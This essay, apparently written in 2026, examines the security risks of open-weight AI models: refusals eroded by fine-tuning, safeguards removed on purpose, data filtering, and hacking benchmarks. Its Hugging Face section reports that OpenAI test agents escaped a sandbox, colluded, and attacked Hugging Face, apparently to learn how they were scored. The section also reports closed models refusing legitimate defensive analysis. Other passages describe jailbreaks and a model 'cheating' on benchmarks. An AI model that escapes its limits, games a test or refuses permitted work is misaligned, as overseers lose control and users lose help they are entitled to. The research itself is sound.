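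The faulty package entered Debian in September 2006 and spread to Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, found the error, and Debian announced it in May 2008. Updating OpenSSL did not repair the keys people had already made. Scott Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily for *When Private Keys Are Public* (2009) and found 751 with weak keys. Thirty per cent of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement were still vulnerable almost six months later.

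Only the vendor could have made this edit to a closed program, so the error shows a real drawback of the right to modify. The original OpenSSL did not have the fault, so Debian's users could not have found it by inspecting the original code.

### How a model learns to refuse

People who adapt AI models can make the same kind of mistake more easily, because no single line of code makes a model refuse a dangerous request. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and picks up harmful knowledge in the process. The developer then trains it to behave well. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse.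 Developers also write trick requests and train the model to resist them.

This later training mostly changes the model's responses and leaves the information it learned earlier in place. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own examples, such as customers' questions with good answers, is training it to answer every time. Nothing in those examples rewards the model for refusing, and because the same weights produce both answers and refusals, the training can weaken the refusals. Research published in 2024 by Xiangyu Qi and others suggests that this can happen quickly because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how the model begins can change the rest of the answer.

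Qi and colleagues had run the first well-known experiments a year earlier, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers, and tested each with 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights secret did not prevent the increase, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model. OpenAI could still inspect the training data and test the result, which Meta could not do with a downloaded Llama.

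In 2025 Cisco's *State of AI Security* reported a similar result for versions of Llama 2 that developers had adapted for medicine, finance and law, which is closer to what businesses do. Those versions were more than 22 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer. That multiple can sound more alarming than the actual rate of harmful answers if the original almost never gave them, and Cisco sells protection for AI systems. But Qi's results point in the same direction.

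Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The new model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave none. The team picked the questions, so this figure does not measure the rate in everyday use. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write bad code. A firm that trained a model on its own careless code would have no obvious reason to check how it answers unrelated questions.

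People who lose safeguards by accident usually want them back. Qi and colleagues found that adding some examples of safe behaviour to the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but did not completely undo it. A firm can also run safety tests on the adapted model. Neither step costs much, but a firm has to know that it needs them, and an improvement in the model's ordinary answers doesn't show that its safeguards have weakened.

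### Removing safeguards on purpose

Other people deliberately remove the refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one popular way, up from about 600 in 2024. The work once required an expert but now takes very little skill. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that the site held more than 6,500 in July under three labels that mean roughly the same thing, or about 0.3 per cent of its two million models. Many are probably copies of the same few originals in different sizes, so the count is better evidence of how easy the change is than of how many people misuse the results.

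Later changes can remove almost all of a model's refusals. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed the refusals from their own open-weight model, gpt-oss. The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it would not answer. With its refusals removed and some extra training, it scored higher than the human experts. The released model probably already contained much of that knowledge.

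Some people want a model with weakened safeguards for harmless reasons. WXXI News notes that users complain when ordinary chatbots refuse innocent requests, and a crime novelist or a security researcher will often run into such refusals. But an altered model gives the same answers to people who want to do harm.

The safeguards on closed models also fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' own figures show that attackers using specially written inputs could still get past the safeguards of major models about half the time when given ten tries. But these attackers have to keep finding inputs that work, and the service's owner may notice. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person can alter the model once and pass it to many others. Filters around the model do not help against altered versions, since anyone who runs one can leave the filters out.

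### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

If safety training only covers up what a model knows, a developer could try not to teach it the dangerous parts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and tried to keep them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They tested the models' ignorance using a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

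Their filter had two steps. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the subject and listed words that signal it, such as "pathogen". Software then searched every training document for those words and passed the 91.58 per cent that contained fewer than two. This search needs little computing and runs on ordinary processors. A small language model read the remaining documents, estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and rejected those above a set score. The team had trained this classifier on about 198,000 documents, some of which experts had labelled. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 AI chips, and the classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model.

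For the main body of data, the team chose a blunter filter and dropped every document the word search flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. A later, smaller phase of training shows how much harmless text this can discard. In that phase the word search alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents, while both steps together removed 4.96 per cent, because the classifier classed nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. The filtered models did no worse on tests unrelated to biology, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

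It was hard to measure what the models still knew, because always picking the longest answer on the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge scores 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance.

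They also held up when the team tried to teach them the missing biology. Their scores were still low after 10,000 rounds of adjustment on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred rounds. This is not a high barrier in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to start could easily go on for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The set they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

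Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in a document that a user provides. The filtered models did well on biology questions when an accompanying abstract contained the answer. This may matter less than it seems, since a person who has found the right document needs the model less. As a further safeguard, the team tried teaching the models false biology, but this often improved their test scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

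Filtering also doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive or from trying to help with a crime. Other groups that filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better at removing knowledge than at changing a model's inclinations. A model can be abusive without any particular facts, but to explain how someone made a virus more infectious, it needs facts that only a small share of documents contain.

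### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not cut the biology data this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

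Removing half of the training documents on a subject has a very different effect from removing nearly all of them. Suppose 200 documents explain a certain fact. A model trained on 100 of them will probably still learn it, but one trained on two may not. This could account for much of the gap between OpenAI's result and that of O'Brien and colleagues, but the models also differed greatly in size, so this is hard to confirm.

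The more useful part of OpenAI's work was its test, before release, of how dangerous attackers could make gpt-oss by altering it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attackers were skilled and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training techniques to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Developers often report how many harmful requests the released model refuses, but that number is a poor guide to how the model will behave once someone has altered it.

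The model's biology scores rose a good deal, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger, but it scored lower than o3 on the others. It hardly improved at hacking. It had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from problems like managing time badly or giving up too soon, which training on 264 hacking exercises did not fix. It solved nothing in simulated networks without hints.

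OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models to estimate how much risk its release would add. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI and SecureBio, an outside group, ran four more tests, on which the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss averaged 3 to 5 points more than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

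The test could also have understated the danger. The hostile training sets were small, the tools around the model were simple, and nobody tried training the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out. Such a test gives a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, and that bound depends on how hard the testers tried. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI set its own standard and made the decision without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. That comparison favours OpenAI, which at least gave outsiders an evaluation to criticise.

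### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trouble with hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found the material in two of the later stages of training, in both the text and the practice tasks, and removed it while keeping general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified these results.

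The filtered model fails 19 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the unfiltered one. It still succeeds at about four tasks in five and does better than the model it replaced. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on a key hacking benchmark. The table gives the scores that the Chinese technology site ITHome published in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* when the weights came out in November.

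| Hacking test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | not given | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | not given | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Moonshot's own test | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | not given | not given |

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Since the best closed models are well ahead, a company can meet that aim and still release a model that is better at hacking than any already available to download. The DeepSeek score suggests that K3.1 Pro may not be better than those, but that is one result on Moonshot's own test.

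Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post, not a technical report, and notes that nobody outside the company could check its numbers before the weights came out. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would also need the unfiltered version to confirm the effect of the filtering. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how quickly further training would raise the score again. This is a serious gap because the company built K3.1 Pro on its earlier open-weight model, K3, and filtered only the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues got their result by filtering from the beginning. K3.1 Pro therefore probably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in its first stage of training.

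Even a thorough filter would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. The dangerous facts in biology appear in a fairly small set of specialist documents, and hardly any users miss them. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes the ability to read code and work out what it will do, which a model learns from all the programming text it sees and which many customers pay for. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and give attack and defence in computer security as their example.

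Hacking is also easier for a model to relearn than biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a practice program worked, so a model can train on thousands of attempts without an expert. In biology, the same kind of check may take a laboratory and weeks of work. Practice on hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss in OpenAI's test, but that model was failing at long tasks in general, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are much better at them.

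### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make safeguards hard to remove. One approach, which a group led by Rishub Tamirisa published in 2024, simulates an attacker during training. The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original so that less returns next time. The developer repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its ordinary skills. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up.

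Results so far are poor. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the first method because it is expensive and delicate, and earlier work had found that it damaged the model's fluency and did not withstand further training. They did test circuit breaking, which roughly matched filtering against direct questions but quickly stopped working under ordinary further training on Wikipedia text that contained no biology. The same training did not change the filtered models. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the related "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model.

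Circuit breaking is still worth adding to filtering. The combination did best overall in O'Brien's tests, because circuit breaking also made it harder for a model to use dangerous information in a document it was given. None of the defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied such documents.

Casper and colleagues write that someone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. For now, a model's size adds to the difficulty. ITHome puts K3.1 Pro's weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, and Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced groups will be able to alter models this large. That protection shrinks as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models catch up, and it does nothing once one such group has published its altered copy.

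Making open models more resistant to retraining also conflicts with the reason people choose them, which is to adapt them to their own needs. A hospital has to be able to retrain the model on its own letters, and a language project has to be able to teach it Finnish. A defence that stopped all further training would leave users with something close to a closed model that runs on their own machines. A defence that blocked only harmful training would have to distinguish it from harmless training in advance, for every use that people might later think of.

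## Whether open models help attackers or defenders more

Determined people can strip the safeguards from any model they can download, so it is safest to assume that criminals get its full abilities. Defenders get them too. Security specialists have argued about this kind of tradeoff since the 1990s, because a tool that finds the weak points in a network is useful both to the network's owner and to an intruder.

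### The argument over security tools

In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked a network for known weaknesses. Critics expected a wave of break-ins that never came, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In 2003 H. D. Moore started Metasploit, an open-source collection of working attacks. Companies use it to test their own defences, and criminals use it to break in.

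The French programmer Benjamin Delpy found that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that an intruder could recover. Microsoft did not treat this as a serious flaw, so in 2011 he published Mimikatz, a program that extracts the passwords. Microsoft later stopped storing passwords this way by default, but many organisations kept using older versions of Windows. In 2017 the NotPetya malware used a version of Mimikatz to spread and did billions of dollars of damage.

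Closed tools of this kind have also reached criminals. Cobalt Strike is a closed program that imitates an intruder. Its vendor checks customers before selling to them, but criminals have used pirated copies for years.

In a 2024 CISA post on the lessons of open source, Cable and Black describe a general consensus among security specialists that publishing these tools has helped defenders more than it has harmed them. They add that attackers would often get the tools anyway. The consensus is a judgement, since nobody has counted the break-ins that Metasploit prevented, and many of the people who share it use these tools for a living. It does rest on long experience, but it depends on two conditions that may or may not hold for AI models.

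Releasing a tool helps defenders only if they can repair what it exposes. They can repair software flaws, since maintainers can run a model on their own code and one fix protects everyone who installs it. However, SATAN and Metasploit mostly dealt with known flaws, often ones that already had a fix. A capable model can find a new flaw and write the attack, so the attack may come before the fix.

The case for release also depends on attackers being able to get the ability without it. One skilled programmer can write something like Mimikatz, but no criminal gang can train a leading AI model. What attackers can get therefore depends on what a handful of companies publish, and on how well the others guard their hosted models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks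 that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can block a trick once they learn of it. After one company publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, releasing a second, equally good model adds little risk, so the first release at each level of ability matters most.

### How far open models trail closed ones

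So far, the first open-weight model at each level of capability has come out some months after the first closed one. Defenders can use this lag to prepare, provided they can use the closed model in the meantime.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag at hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. It also tested them in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

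GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full run in the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

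The simulated networks in these tests had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they are probably slightly better than it measured.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 on a par with Opus 4.6 at hacking. It rated the model's overall ability on a par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models in both hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

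AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 with unusually large jumps in hacking ability. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at turning them into attacks, completing 130 such tasks in six hours compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen of Reuters note that nobody had verified Z.ai's figures.

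Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. In another test, GLM-5.3 took control of a program through a known flaw in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear open ones, but on this point its results broadly agree with the US government's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind.

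| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
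| Anthropic, attacks on Chrome | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Just under 5 months |

Irregular, a security research company, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. The best closed models had improved again by the time an open model reached their April level.

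Some scores probably overstate what GLM-5.3 can do. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reproduced from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what someone has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were there from the start, which is what an attacker needs. This problem does not affect Anthropic's work with human researchers, in which GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser.

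### What a head start is worth

In this example, with invented numbers, a program that runs on a million servers has a flaw that only a model as good as Mythos Preview can find. The program's maintainers get early access to the closed model and publish a fix a month later. The fix installs automatically and immediately on 70 per cent of the servers. Among the rest, half of those still exposed are updated in any six months. Attackers get an equally strong open-weight model five months after the closed one appeared, which is four months after the fix.

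On that day about 189,000 servers are still exposed. With no lag, all one million would be. Doubling the lag to ten months would still leave about 106,000 exposed, more than half of 189,000, because the remaining owners are the slow ones. If the open model's developer held back the weights for an extra two weeks, as Z.ai did, the number would fall only to about 178,000.

Now suppose there are many such programs, and the maintainers of one in ten never got early access. All the servers running those programs are exposed when the open model arrives. The average per program rises to about 270,000, and more than a third of this comes from the programs that nobody checked. Giving their maintainers early access would bring the average back to 189,000, while five more months of lag would bring it to about 195,000. If these proportions are anywhere near right, widening early access would do about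 as much good as doubling the lag, and closed developers can widen access without anyone else's agreement.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was one of the organisations that got early access to Mythos. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes how Mozilla made more than a year's worth of fixes in 30 days. It argues that the order of access was crucial, since an attacker with the same model could have searched Firefox for bugs first.

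jyn, in *a year to fix security*, a blog post from just after Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed. Firefox ought to be one of the easier cases, because it updates itself.

### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

The research organisation Epoch AI tested how well this protects people. It told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the changes that Mozilla's programmers had made to the public code since its release. According to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model worked out without help which changes were security fixes, chose flaws that remained in the released version, and combined them into an attack. The attack would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page with that version.

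The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each release took the model 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. To escape the browser's sandbox, the model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it found anew each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in version 159.0 on 27 October.

So even a project with months of early access, automatic updates and a well-funded security team had a gap that an open-weight model could exploit. Part of the gap arose because Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's fixes were visible in public code before users received them. But closed code offers only limited protection. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working attacks for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Given 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced 8 complete attacks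 that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Comparing the old and new versions of a program used to require scarce experts, but a model can now do much of that work.

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, and failed. Chrome's code is mostly public too, so visible fixes don't make a browser easy to attack if its other defences are strong enough. The result doesn't show that Chrome is safe from the next model. Epoch AI advises software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

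### The October wave and Lambert's doubts

Nathan Lambert writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people were wrong to fear open weights, though he granted that hacking was a more tangible danger than the ones they had worried about before. In the autumn he wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, security incidents would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level and had been public for over a month without much visible effect.

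Then came a wave of serious disclosures that people called "Black October". It included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code. The number of reported hacks rose as well, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On 30 October Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

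Lambert quotes warnings that he thought exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert finds the writer Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable. Mowshowitz expected that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software, and he predicted chaos. Lambert replies that so far the chaos has been confined to people who run large digital services, though this could change.

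He largely stands by his claim, but says he is nervous about it and is no security expert. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who had described a new period of instability without predicting collapse. He fairly points out that finding the flaw is only one of several steps in the Firefox attack, because the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

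The October wave is weaker evidence about open models than its timing suggests. A rise in disclosures mostly means that defenders are finding more flaws, and researchers working with OpenAI's closed models found PHP2Shell. Lambert also points out that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of thefts, so we can infer little about AI from Binance's losses. We can't tell from a published flaw which model, if any, an attacker used. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, but they would also be overstretched if the system were close to its limits.

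A larger weakness in his argument is that he infers what would have happened in April from what happened after August, even though defenders used the months between to find and fix flaws with the closed models. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is evidence that a head start helps, or that attackers are slow to adopt new tools. It is much weaker evidence about a leak that gave everyone the model on the same day. However, most software projects had no early access to Mythos, and attackers with GLM-5.3 did not bring them down. This counts against the warnings of disaster, at least for the first two months.

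### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most discussed hacking incident of 2026, the attackers were closed models and the defenders used an open one. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models inside a sandbox meant to have no internet connection. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the models got out, reached the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. No OpenAI employee had told them to, and none knew about it for several days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

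METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to work out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face's security team first saw many simultaneous attempts to break in. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, co-founder Thomas Wolf told an audience in Helsinki that some attempts were clumsy, but that so many running in parallel did not look like the work of a person. He said the attackers stole no critical data.

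To understand the attack, the team had to study the attackers' code and methods. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which misclassified the analysis of an attack as an attempt at one. After trying several models, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could adapt and run on its own machines. Perrigo writes that the company credited the open model with detecting the intrusion. Wolf says more specifically that people noticed the attack and the model helped them analyse it.

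Supporters of open models saw this as a practical demonstration of their case. Keeping weights secret had not prevented the attack, since OpenAI had lost control of models that nobody outside could download. A filter cannot easily distinguish an investigator from a criminal, because both ask about the same code. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that without open models the best defensive tools would belong to a few rich organisations. The defenders also did not need the strongest model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the attackers but still good enough to help work out what they had done.

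But Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because the model would do what the closed models refused to do, and SaferAI had found that it would do the same for attackers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's claim overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what was happening, but if open-weight models gain the same abilities within several months, someone could deliberately repeat the attack from machines that no company controls.

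The hosted services also chose to refuse, and they could change that without publishing any weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). With such access in July, Hugging Face might not have needed the Chinese model. But registration takes time, and small organisations are less likely to have registered before they are attacked. They would also have to send records of the break-in to another company.

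Running a downloaded model brings its own risk. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) covers CISA's advice that summer on models released without their training data. The agency recommends treating them as closed software with an incomplete record of its origin, and taking stricter precautions. A security team that uses such a model on its most sensitive records has good reason to follow that advice, though Hugging Face at least kept the records on its own machines.

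More than 70 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, signed a letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models. They argued that defenders need abilities comparable to those of attackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that people need to run them. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he also opposed a ban, but he disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and warned that attackers have a built-in advantage in hacking and biology.

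### Biology, where there is nothing to install

The case that open models help attackers more is much stronger for biology than for hacking. Software maintainers with five months' early use of a hacking model can find and fix flaws. Five months with a biology model would help defenders far less, because a vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to take it. Governments can prepare for many diseases at once, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, but they would have to set up such measures before an attack.

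The other condition, that attackers would have the ability anyway, is uncertain. Much of the relevant biology is published, but laboratory skill is harder to acquire, and researchers are unsure how much of it a model can supply. They test this with uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that secrecy about such tests may keep dangerous details from spreading but makes the results hard for outsiders to check or compare.

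Here a closed developer's ability to monitor its users is more clearly useful. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. But the example shows that a hosted model can give dangerous help before anyone notices. Open-weight models also block less to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

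In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting rather than trying to ban open models in advance, which he thinks would use up political goodwill and fail. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack he looked at killed no one. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so a letter campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. At that point, he predicts, governments will panic and ban the models. He expects hacking to go the same way, with billions in damage and a strong reaction well before society collapses.

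The best objection, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one during the short period when the models are only a little dangerous. He thinks this unlikely, because better tools should also tempt more people to try. But his plan also depends on the government's reaction working. A ban could stop the next release, but attackers would keep every model they had already downloaded. Defenders could keep repairing software for years to protect it from hackers using those models, whereas in biology, governments would have to hope that the strongest model already in circulation made attackers only a little better.

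## Open research, competition and the pace of AI development

The quality of the next downloadable model depends partly on what developers tell each other about training. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it the same day but learns little about how to train a better one. A paper on a new training method may save a rival laboratory months of failed experiments, even though it doesn't provide a model.

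### How publication corrects mistakes

In 2022 a team at DeepMind published a study of how best to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more training text. The team estimated the best balance in three ways. Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third estimate. They did not have DeepMind's measurements, so they read the data points off charts in the paper. DeepMind's formula did not fit those points, and its margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, while the team had probably done fewer than 500. When Epoch AI redid the calculation, the third method agreed with the other two, and DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early.

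The error did not change the study's main advice, but other developers were using the formula. If DeepMind had kept the study to itself, only its own staff could have found the mistake. The correction still took two years and required people with the time and skill to redo someone else's work.

Shared tests help in a similar way. Tan and colleagues note that EleutherAI's open collection of tests for language models has become an industry standard, so groups can compare their models without each writing its own tests.

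Publication also speeds up research. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared phases in which competitors could see the best solution so far with phases in which they could not. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval. Seeing the best solution mostly helps people refine it, so the open phases didn't necessarily make 2.3 times as much progress.

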